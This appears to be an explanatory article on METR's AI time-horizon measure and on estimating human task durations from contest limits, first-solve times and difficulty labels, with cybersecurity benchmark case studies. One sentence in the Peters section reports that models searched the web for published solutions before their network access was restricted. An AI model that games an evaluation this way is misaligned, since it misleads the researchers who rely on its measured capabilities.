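# Estimating AI time horizons from benchmarks that nobody timed humans on

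## What a time horizon is and what it needs from human timings

An AI model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works. AI agents (models with tools, working on their own) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

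The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, are hard to interpret. A score of 60% on one benchmark may be a far greater feat than 90% on another, and new models eventually reach the top of the scale. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans gives a scale long enough for both GPT-2 (2019), with a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025), with one of 110 minutes. The writer Richard Ngo had already proposed rating AI this way in 2023, and METR carried out the measurements.

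METR's chart of time horizons against release dates soon became a standard reference in arguments about how fast AI is advancing. It covers mostly software work, and it relies on timing people as they do the tasks. Most benchmarks in other fields have no such timings, so anyone who wants a time horizon for mathematics or law has to estimate quantities that METR mostly measured.

### METR's procedure

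METR begins with tasks that a program can score. The 2025 paper used 170 of them from three suites:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human durations from 1 minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied 7 open-ended problems in machine-learning research, all rated at 8 hours.
- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single steps of 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote these to get a reading on models such as GPT-2, which fail at anything longer.

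One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes 8 hours. A task must be a single, connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up.

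Next, people do the tasks. For HCAST, contractors work in the same computer environment as the AI agents, with their screens and audio recorded to deter cheating. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other contractors' times. METR's own staff did the SWAA steps in a web application built for the purpose, because the usual set-up adds seconds to tens of seconds of overhead, which would swamp a two-second task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human duration. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours; it averages the logarithms.)

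Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the 2025 paper, and METR marks every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold for success. In HCAST, this is the target that the contractors also had to reach.

The last step is to fit a separate S-shaped curve for each model, relating its chance of success on a task to how long the task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the human duration at which its curve crosses 50%.

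### The curve and its formulas

A research note that METR published in March 2026 writes the curve as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the task's human duration, h is the model's time horizon in the same unit as t, and β is the slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task duration at which the model has a 50% chance of success, called the 50% time horizon.

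The formula is easier to grasp in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. It then becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

so each doubling of human duration divides the odds by 2^β. Take a model with a time horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 1. Its odds on a 4-hour task are 2/4, or one success for every two failures, which is a 33% chance. On an 8-hour task it has a 20% chance and on a 30-minute task an 80% chance.

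Turning the equation round gives the time horizon at any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% the term in brackets is 1/4, so a slope of 1 puts the 80% time horizon at a quarter of the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.77 and 1. (These slopes are for natural logarithms. Some authors use base 2, which makes the slopes 0.69 times as large.) An error in the slope changes the time horizon more at higher success rates. The example model, whose 50% time horizon is 2 hours, has a 99% time horizon of 73 seconds if β is 1 and 23 seconds if β is 0.8.

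METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result. To estimate the margin of error, METR redraws the data at random thousands of times, first families, then tasks, then runs, and refits the curve each time. The margins are wide, but the errors go in the same direction for every model, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises all of their estimated time horizons. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single model's time horizon.

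A model that succeeds at half of two-hour tasks seldom has an even chance on each one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

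### Human duration in place of difficulty

The logistic curve comes from item response theory, the statistical theory behind many school and university tests. The theory is used to estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together, from the record of right and wrong answers, when neither is known beforehand. Questions that only strong candidates get right are rated as hard, and candidates are rated as strong if they get those questions right. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is σ(b(θ − d)), where θ is the candidate's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and b is the question's slope.

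Abilities and difficulties found in this way have no natural unit. Adding 5 to all of them, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every prediction unchanged, so an ability of 1.3 is meaningful only relative to other abilities on the same scale.

METR replaces the unknown difficulty d with ln t, the logarithm of human duration, and fits a slope for each model instead of each task. Ability then becomes ln h, where h is a duration in minutes or hours. Kwa and colleagues point out that METR can then fit each model separately, whereas in ordinary item response theory one candidate's score may depend on who else took the test.

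Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this capability anchoring and trace it to earlier work such as the Lexile Framework for reading. They break it into three steps. An analyst first estimates the tasks' difficulties and the models' abilities from which models solved which tasks. The analyst then relates those difficulties to an outside measurement of the tasks, here human duration. Finally, the analyst finds the value of that measurement at which each model has a 50% chance of success. METR does the first two steps at once when it fits its curve, by assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human duration. That assumption needs to be tested with data, and whether it holds can differ between fields.

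The research group Epoch AI does not use human timings in its Epoch Capabilities Index. This lets it combine many benchmarks into one scale, but nobody can convert the resulting scores into hours.

### What "human duration" can mean

People take different amounts of time on the same task, and some don't finish it, so the definition of t used so far, "how long the task takes people", doesn't give a single number. Suppose four contractors attempt a task with an eight-hour limit. Three finish it, in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and the fourth gives up after 6. Analysts have to choose how to turn results like these into one value of t.

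| Meaning of human duration | Value for this task | Ratio to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successful attempts | 3 hours | 1 |
| Hours worked per success, failed attempts included | 5.2 hours | 1.7 |
| Fastest solver's time | 2 hours | 0.67 |
| Time allowed | 8 hours | 2.7 |
| Time of someone who already knows the project (5 to 18 times faster than the first row) | 10 to 36 minutes | 0.06 to 0.2 |

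These ratios also apply to the time horizon. The curve depends only on the difference between ln h and ln t, so multiplying every human duration in a suite by 2.7 also multiplies every model's time horizon by 2.7, without changing the slope or the doubling time. If the ratio is larger for long tasks than for short ones, the doubling time changes too.

METR uses the first row for most of its tasks. The geometric mean suits the data because people's times on a task are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and it predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean. Leaving out the failures is more debatable. Kwa and colleagues did so partly because they would have needed many more attempts to chart how people's success grows with time spent. Many failures also seemed to have causes that don't apply to models: contractors lacked the expertise, got bored or were interrupted, and the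 pay scheme rewarded them for guessing or quitting early and moving on to a task they could do.

Averaging only the successful attempts biases human times towards short durations, since slow attempts are more likely to fail. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking failed attempts into account raises time horizons by 28 to 47%, but changes doubling times by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend itself could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, but the public data are not enough to test this.

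Kwa and colleagues applied the procedure for models to their own contractors, counting failures in full, and got a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours. One might expect about 8 hours, since METR paid the contractors for up to 8 hours a task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low, for the same reasons that led METR to set the failures aside.

The fastest time matters because for some contests it is the only one on record. How far it falls below the typical time depends on how many people tried and how much their times vary. METR's March 2026 note estimates that 80% of individual successful attempts lie within a factor of about 3 of a task's true duration. With that much spread, the fastest of four people needs a little under half the typical time, and the gap widens as more people take part.

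Some task lengths in METR's own suite are time limits rather than completion times. RE-Bench participants were told to score as high as they could in 8 hours, so there was no completion time to measure. METR rates all these tasks at 8 hours and counts a model's run as a success if it matches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours. The limit can serve as the task length because people use all of it and the bar for success depends on what they achieved in that time. Neither condition holds when many people finish well before the limit.

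Familiarity makes the largest difference in the table, though there is little evidence for its size. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the people who maintained the code with outside contractors. On the four issues where they had both times, maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, or roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The lowest ratio understates the gap, because that contractor's solution earned only a quarter of the marks. One issue required writing simple comments across ten files. A maintainer did it in under five minutes and a contractor took an hour and a half, while three AI models failed in all 30 attempts. Based on the maintainer's time, the models should have managed it easily. The contractor's time predicted their results much better, presumably because the models were also new to the code.

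METR advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Its durations probably overstate how long the same work would take a professional already working on the project. Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, but nobody has shown that the two errors cancel.

The contractors, whom METR calls baseliners, are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. Even so, each of their times includes some overhead. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and saw that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

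### What most benchmarks lack

To repeat METR's procedure on another benchmark, an analyst needs to know how long each task takes a human and how each model did on each task. Most benchmarks include only the questions and a scoring rule, and model developers report only one overall percentage per model.

Without human durations, an analyst can still work out which tasks are hard for models and rank the models by ability, but can't express the ranking in hours. Without per-task results, the analyst can't fit the curve, because it has two unknowns, h and β, and many pairs of them produce the same overall score of, say, 60%. If both are missing, the analyst has to assume a spread of durations as well as a slope.

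Per-task results are easy to publish, since whoever ran the model already has them. The official repository of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, includes them, so Kwa and colleagues could compute time horizons for six models on that benchmark without running anything themselves.

Timing humans is expensive. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 human attempts that took 2,529 hours. For another purpose, it puts a mid-level Google engineer's pay at $143.61 an hour. At that rate, the hours would cost about $363,000, not counting the work of designing tasks, recruiting contractors and checking recordings. Many attempts also yield no duration because they fail. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded.

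Human timings also cost more for longer tasks, which matter most for new models. Suppose METR wanted four successful timings of a task that takes a 40-hour week, and half of the attempts failed after a full week's work. It would need about eight attempts and 320 hours, or about $46,000 for one task. Few people with the right expertise will spend a week on someone else's test, and contractors must also work without AI tools, which most of them presumably now use at work.

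Even METR has not timed humans on every task. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the durations of 21 of the 169 tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the larger suite that followed have durations supplied by an expert, because METR either could not obtain timings or judged them invalid.

### Where measurement stands in late 2026

That larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 66 from SWAA and 5 from RE-Bench. METR (2026) introduced it in January and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. Almost immediately, models became too capable for the suite to measure well. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that the tasks used in the original calculation had mostly taken contractors 8 hours or less, and that it needed longer ones.

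To place the 50% point of a curve, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. No task in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and few come close. When a model passes nearly every task, there is little or no data near the 50% point, so a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few RE-Bench problems on which the model had done very well. In May 2026, METR added an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable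 with this suite.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a new round of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added some tasks that are more open-ended and others that, by its estimates, people would need much more time to finish than anything in the first suite. In one open-ended task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge the results, so the task has no automatic pass mark.

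*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information's coverage of the update. This doubling time means growth of about tenfold a year. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 207 days, or about 3.4-fold growth a year, from 2019 to 2025, with hints of a faster pace from 2024.

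Every task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes a person less than a working week, and at the current pace AI time horizons should double again within four months. It is hard to time people on tasks fast enough to keep up with that growth. For its longest tasks, METR now relies on estimated durations, as analysts of other benchmarks have always had to.

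## Durations taken from contest time limits and first-solve times

Many benchmarks reuse problems from timed mathematics, programming and hacking competitions. Organisers seldom publish how long each entrant spent on each problem, so analysts usually have only the time limit for the whole event or, for some hacking contests, the time at which the first team solved each problem. Analysts can use either figure to estimate how long a problem takes a human, but the estimate can be wrong by a large factor.

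### A time limit covers the whole paper

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school contest whose problems AI developers often use as a benchmark, gives contestants 180 minutes to solve 15 problems. The limit is an upper bound on total solving time only for contestants who solve all 15, since someone who would need five hours runs out of time. It also doesn't determine the time for each problem, which could be 2 minutes or 60.

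The usual shortcut is to divide the time limit by the number of problems. For a contest with 15 problems and a three-hour limit, this gives 12 minutes each. If a model solves 10 of the 15, its odds of success are 2 to 1. Because every problem has the same assumed length, the data contain no information about the slope, which is how quickly success falls as problems get longer, and the analyst has to assume one. With a slope of 1, the time horizon is 24 minutes. This estimate is an extrapolation, because it is twice the assumed length of every problem in the contest.

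AIME problems get harder towards the end, so a gradual rise in solving time is more realistic. If each problem takes about 18% longer than the one before, the last takes ten times as long as the first. With the total still at 180 minutes, the first problem takes 3 minutes, the eighth 9.4 and the last 29.8. With a slope of 1, the model's chance on a problem of length t is h/(h + t). The 15 chances add up to 10 when h is 20.5 minutes.

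If the analyst fixes the slope, the estimated time horizon doesn't depend on which ten problems the model solved. With per-task results, the analyst can fit the slope too. If the model solved exactly the ten shortest problems, the best-fitting curve drops vertically from 100% to 0% between the tenth problem (13.1 minutes) and the eleventh (15.4 minutes), and the time horizon is about 14 minutes.

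| Assumed durations | Slope | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes for every problem | Assumed to be 1 | 24 minutes |
| Rising from 3 to 30 minutes | Assumed to be 1 | 20.5 minutes |
| Rising from 3 to 30 minutes, ten shortest solved | Fitted | About 14 minutes |

The total time assumed can matter more than how it is split among the problems. If strong contestants finish the contest in 90 minutes, every duration halves, and so does every time horizon in the table. If typical contestants work for the full 180 minutes and solve only five problems, they spend 36 minutes per success, which would triple the time horizons. These choices can move the time horizon for the same score of 10 out of 15 anywhere from 7 to 72 minutes.

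### The fastest of many entrants

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), entrants break into deliberately vulnerable programs or servers to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The organisers' server logs every submission, so it is easy to see when the first team solved each problem. Players call this first blood. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 problems from four such contests, uses first-solve times to give its difficulty ratings a basis in human performance. They run from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. (Researchers have since used Cybench to test BRIDGE, a method that infers durations from which models succeed.)

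First-solve times are measured on people, but only on the fastest solver of each problem. Suppose solvers' times vary as much as those of METR's contractors, so that 80% lie within a factor of 3 of the typical time. One solver in ten would then need less than a third of the typical time. The chance that at least one solver is that fast would be 65% (1 − 0.9^10) in a field of 10 and 99.5% in a field of 50.

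If the times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest time is, on average,

fastest = typical × e^(−σm)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, which is 0.86 for the spread just described. The number m is the expected distance, in standard deviations, between the best solver and the middle of the field. It increases with the number of solvers, but more and more slowly.

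| Solvers | m | Share of typical time | Fastest time on a 3-hour problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 41% | 75 minutes |
| 10 | 1.54 | 27% | 48 minutes |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12% | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6% | 11 minutes |

The last rows are rough, because reading a problem and running the necessary tools always takes some time. On the other hand, open contests attract both beginners and professionals, whose times probably vary more than those of METR's contractors.

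First-solve times also shorten easy problems more than hard ones in the same contest, because easy problems have more solvers. If a 30-minute problem has 1,000 solvers and a 10-hour problem has 10, their first-solve times would be about 2 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes. The harder problem takes 20 times as long but appears to take 86 times as long. A model that advances from the easier problem to the harder one seems to have doubled its time horizon 6.4 times instead of 4.3, so progress looks about 50% faster than it is.

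First-solve times also depend on when the clock starts. If it starts when the contest opens, a problem's time includes whatever the team that solved it first did beforehand, such as solving other problems. Teams are most likely to put off hard problems, which further widens the gap between the times for easy and hard ones. Cybench's longest time, nearly 25 hours, may include sleep and much work on other problems.

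Entrants are often teams, too. If a team of five solves a problem in an hour, it may have put in five hours of labour, or one member may have solved it alone while the others did something else. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, avoids some of this ambiguity by defining a "hacking horizon" in terms of how long tasks take a top professional team of five. First-solve times suit that definition better than one based on a single typical expert.

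First-solve times also depend on when a problem was released. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) analyses first-solve times for 423 practice machines that the training platform Hack The Box released between March 2017 and October 2025. They fell by about 16% a year, or roughly three quarters over the whole period, and the sharpest drops came after the arrival of large language models and AI hacking agents. A recent first-solve time may therefore come from a person using an AI assistant, and a problem from 2025 can look shorter than an equally hard one from 2018.

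### Peters's study of hacking tasks

The software engineer Sean Peters was among the first to build time horizons on such data, in a self-funded project. His *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) follows METR's procedure but estimates most of the human durations. It covers 552 tasks from five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Human durations | Where the durations came from |
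|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench, very short terminal commands | 200 | 1 to 30 seconds | Peters's estimates, after doing some of the tasks by hand |
| NL2Bash, turning English into commands | 162 | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | AI-assisted estimates |
| InterCode-CTF, problems for beginners | 100 | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | AI-assisted estimates, with easier Cybench problems as reference points |
| NYU CTF, from a university contest | 50 | 2 minutes to 6 hours | AI-assisted estimates, with Cybench problems as reference points |
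| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 25 hours | First-solve times, nearly all unchanged after an AI-assisted review |

Only 7% of the tasks had first-solve times, but these also served as reference points for another 150 tasks. For the AI-assisted estimates, Peters judged a few tasks personally, asked Claude Opus 4 to estimate others, reviewed its answers and repeated the process. Peters had hoped to collect submission times from old contest websites instead, but most had disappeared or were inaccessible.

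Nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each task once. On the contest problems, they could use their tools at most 15 or 25 times. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on all of these problems without running the models. The best models of mid-2025 had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, and the trend across seven leading models doubled about every 5 months. The small model o4-mini slightly outperformed the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributes this mostly to chance, because each model attempted each task only once and few tasks were longer than 10 minutes.

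METR's time horizon for software tasks was about 60 minutes at the time, ten times as long. Peters offers two kinds of explanation. First, elite contest teams are probably much faster than the professionals METR hired, so the human durations may be too short. Second, hacking may really be harder for models. It often involves long exploration with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin an attack, whereas programmers can usually find and fix their mistakes. A reader commenting on *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* pointed out that first-solve times are the fastest, not typical, and Peters agreed that this could account for a significant part of the gap.

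It could even account for all of it, since with the spread assumed above, the fastest of about 170 solvers needs a tenth of the typical time. But the limit on tool use also held the models back, and some errors had the opposite effect. Most of the problems and their solutions were public, so models had probably seen many of them in training. Before restricting the models' network access, Peters also caught them searching the web for published solutions.

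Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box contest held three months earlier, gives a very different time horizon for AI agents, about one hour. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the result, from a field of 8,129 registered human teams and four AI agents. Petrov and Volkov timed each human team from when it first opened a problem until it submitted the flag, which excludes time spent on other problems. They say the hour is the median participant's time, but they label the chart of this result as using the top 1% of human teams. They also varied the share of teams that counted as experts and found that the time horizon stayed within the same order of magnitude.

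That one-hour time horizon shows that AI agents of early 2025 could reach a horizon in hacking close to METR's figure for software. It doesn't show by itself that Peters's durations were ten times too short, because the agents also differed. The best agent at Cyber Apocalypse solved 20 of 62 problems with software that its developers had spent about 500 hours building.

### Durations from security professionals

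Peters later planned a follow-up with the engineer Jack Payne to address the main weaknesses by using a paid expert's time estimates, three to five runs per task, and real software vulnerabilities in addition to contest problems. It became the first major study from Lyptus Research, which Peters founded in Sydney. The study was published in April 2026 and covers 291 tasks from the original five benchmarks plus CVEBench and CyberGym. Ten security professionals took part, and according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, the dataset includes records of completed tasks and time estimates that the professionals calibrated.

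The best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had time horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. Joel Becker, a METR researcher who had recommended grants for the work, called Lyptus's time estimates reasonable in a comment on its funding application, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*.

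The new durations differ greatly from the old ones. The Lyptus figures below come from *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of Lyptus's report. The last column compares the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Benchmark | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus, 2026 | Change in midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes | 7.5 times longer |
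| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes | 3.3 times longer |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes | 11 times longer |
| NYU CTF | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours | 4.5 times longer |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours | 2.2 times longer |

Lyptus used fewer tasks and may have left out some of the shortest and longest, so the ranges are only a rough guide. Still, Cybench's shortest duration rose almost twentyfold and its longest fell by three quarters, as one would expect if first-solve times are too short for easy problems and too long for the hardest. Peters also used the easier Cybench problems as reference points for InterCode-CTF, where the midpoint rose most. Peters's 6-minute time horizon fell within the InterCode-CTF range, so the InterCode-CTF estimates probably did more to lower it than the first-solve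 times of the harder Cybench problems.

Longer durations for short tasks also help explain why progress since 2019 looks slower in the new study. If time horizons doubled every 5 months and reached 6 minutes in June 2025, they would have been about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, the date Peters gives for GPT-2. No task in the suite was that short. Lyptus's chart puts GPT-2 at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. From that much higher starting point, models needed far fewer doublings to reach the time horizons of 2026.

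The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a separate suite of hacking tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours. AISI gives each model 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success.

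If the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found for software, between 4 and 6, also applies to hacking, Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was between 1 and 1.6 hours. Lyptus's trend since 2024 implies at most about two hours for the best models of that month. Two suites with durations from professionals therefore give roughly similar estimates, both far above Peters's 6 minutes, even allowing for a few months of progress.

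In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and this stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. Only six tasks in the suite take 8 hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, so AISI can't tell how long their time horizons are.

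### Better durations, newer models and larger budgets

Between Peters's study and Lyptus's, the longest time horizon in hacking rose from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours, a factor of 32. Lyptus's models were about eight months newer, which at its recent doubling time of 5.7 months would multiply the time horizon by 2.6. That leaves a factor of about 12 for differences in the durations, the choice of tasks, the number of attempts and the limits on the models. This remainder may be smaller, because Lyptus's two best models were above its trend. Both studies tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so rescoring Peters's runs of these two models with the professionals' durations would isolate the effect of the durations.

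The changes in the table of durations are large enough to explain most of that factor, but the models' token budgets matter too. Lyptus measured their effect directly by giving GPT-5.3 Codex 2 million tokens per task, then retrying the failures with 10 million. The Decoder reports that the time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4, with the same model and human durations.

Part of this increase comes from the second attempt rather than the extra tokens. If a model's attempts were independent and its slope were 1, a second attempt at every failed task would multiply the time horizon by 2.4, even with the same budget. The real effect is probably smaller, since models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. A fairer test would give the model two attempts at each budget.

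Switching to a newer model at a fixed token budget raised the time horizon less than increasing the budget did. *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum*, an attendee's account of a July 2026 meeting, reports that Lyptus later measured a time horizon of 5.1 hours for GPT-5.5 with 2 million tokens, 1.6 times that of GPT-5.3 Codex. Retrying the tasks it failed with up to 50 million tokens raised the share of tasks solved from 80.7% to 92.4% and the time horizon to more than 12 hours, beyond which Lyptus doesn't consider its estimates reliable.

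AISI's fixed limit on budgets keeps them from distorting its trend, but it also hides some of the progress. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger, whereas earlier models soon stopped improving as budgets grew. Without the limit, the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

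These effects also affect comparisons with software engineering. METR's software estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, nearly four times Lyptus's hacking estimate of 3.2 hours for the same model. For GPT-5.3 Codex, a larger token budget and a second attempt changed the estimate by almost as large a factor. A fourfold gap between the two fields is therefore weak evidence that models are worse at hacking than at software engineering, even when professionals supplied the durations.

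## Durations taken from difficulty labels and input length

Benchmarks that don't come from contests have no time limits to use, but many label their questions easy, medium or hard, and others list the length of each document or video. An analyst can turn either into a proxy for how long a human would take.

### From a label to a number of minutes

To get durations from difficulty labels, an analyst picks a typical time for each label and assumes how much task times vary around it. In the simplest version, every task with the same label gets the same time, such as 20 minutes for every "medium" problem.

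Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard problems. A weaker model solves 90%, 70% and 40% of them, and a stronger model solves 98%, 90% and 70%. The analyst is fairly sure that easy problems take 5 minutes and medium ones 20, but "hard" could mean 40 minutes or 2 hours. The best-fitting curves give these time horizons:

| Meaning of "hard" | Weaker model | Stronger model | Doublings between them |
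|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 32 minutes | 70 minutes | 1.1 |
| 2 hours | 68 minutes | 5 hours 10 minutes | 2.2 |

Tripling the time for one label doubles the weaker model's time horizon and more than quadruples the stronger one's. The stronger model still solves most of the hard problems, so its 50% point lies beyond the last label, and the analyst has to extend the curve to reach it. If the two models came out a year apart, the change also cuts the estimated doubling time from 11 months in the first row to five and a half in the second. Multiplying every duration by the same number would not have changed the doubling time.

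The assumed spread matters much less when the bands are narrow. If tasks in a band from 15 minutes to 1 hour are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, treating them all as 30-minute tasks lowers the fitted slope by only a few per cent. Open-ended bands are more troublesome because their midpoint depends on where the open end is assumed to lie. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of "under 15 minutes" is 3.9 minutes if the shortest task takes 1 minute, and 8.7 minutes if it takes 5.

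### The time bands of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a screened set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench, has difficulty labels that are already expressed in time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three per task. Their main job was to screen out unclear bug reports and unfair tests, but they also estimated how long each fix would take.

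Annotators following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to understand the problem, find a solution and write it, assuming the engineer had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They chose from four time bands, which Kwa and colleagues later converted into single durations.

| Band | OpenAI's description | Tasks | Duration used by Kwa and colleagues | Contractors' average time |
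|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | A trivial change, such as adding assertions | 196 | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes (4 tasks) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 259 | 30 minutes | Not timed |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function or editing several files | 42 | 2 hours | 2 hours 12 minutes (2 tasks) |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs a lot of research | 3 | 8 hours | Not timed |

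These estimates are probably low. The annotators had just read the original fix, which makes a bug look quicker to solve. The estimates also leave out the hours spent learning the code and assume that the engineer finds the solution, which OpenAI didn't expect a typical engineer to do every time. Epoch AI found that the estimates correlate well with the amount of code changed, and that fixes in the shortest band change only 5 lines on average, but finding the right lines can take much longer than writing them.

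### METR's check of its own trend

Kwa and colleagues used the bands to test whether the trend on METR's tasks also appeared on tasks METR hadn't chosen. They set each band's duration to the geometric mean of its two ends, with 16 hours as the upper end of the longest band. Time horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

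They attribute this to annotators underestimating the easy tasks most. Contractors attempted four tasks from the shortest band and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only the 8-minute task belonged in that band. The two tasks they attempted from the 1-to-4-hour band each took between 2 and 3 hours, as labelled. Labels that are too short for easy tasks lower the time horizons of weak models, which makes later progress look faster. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. The stronger o1 had a time horizon of 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

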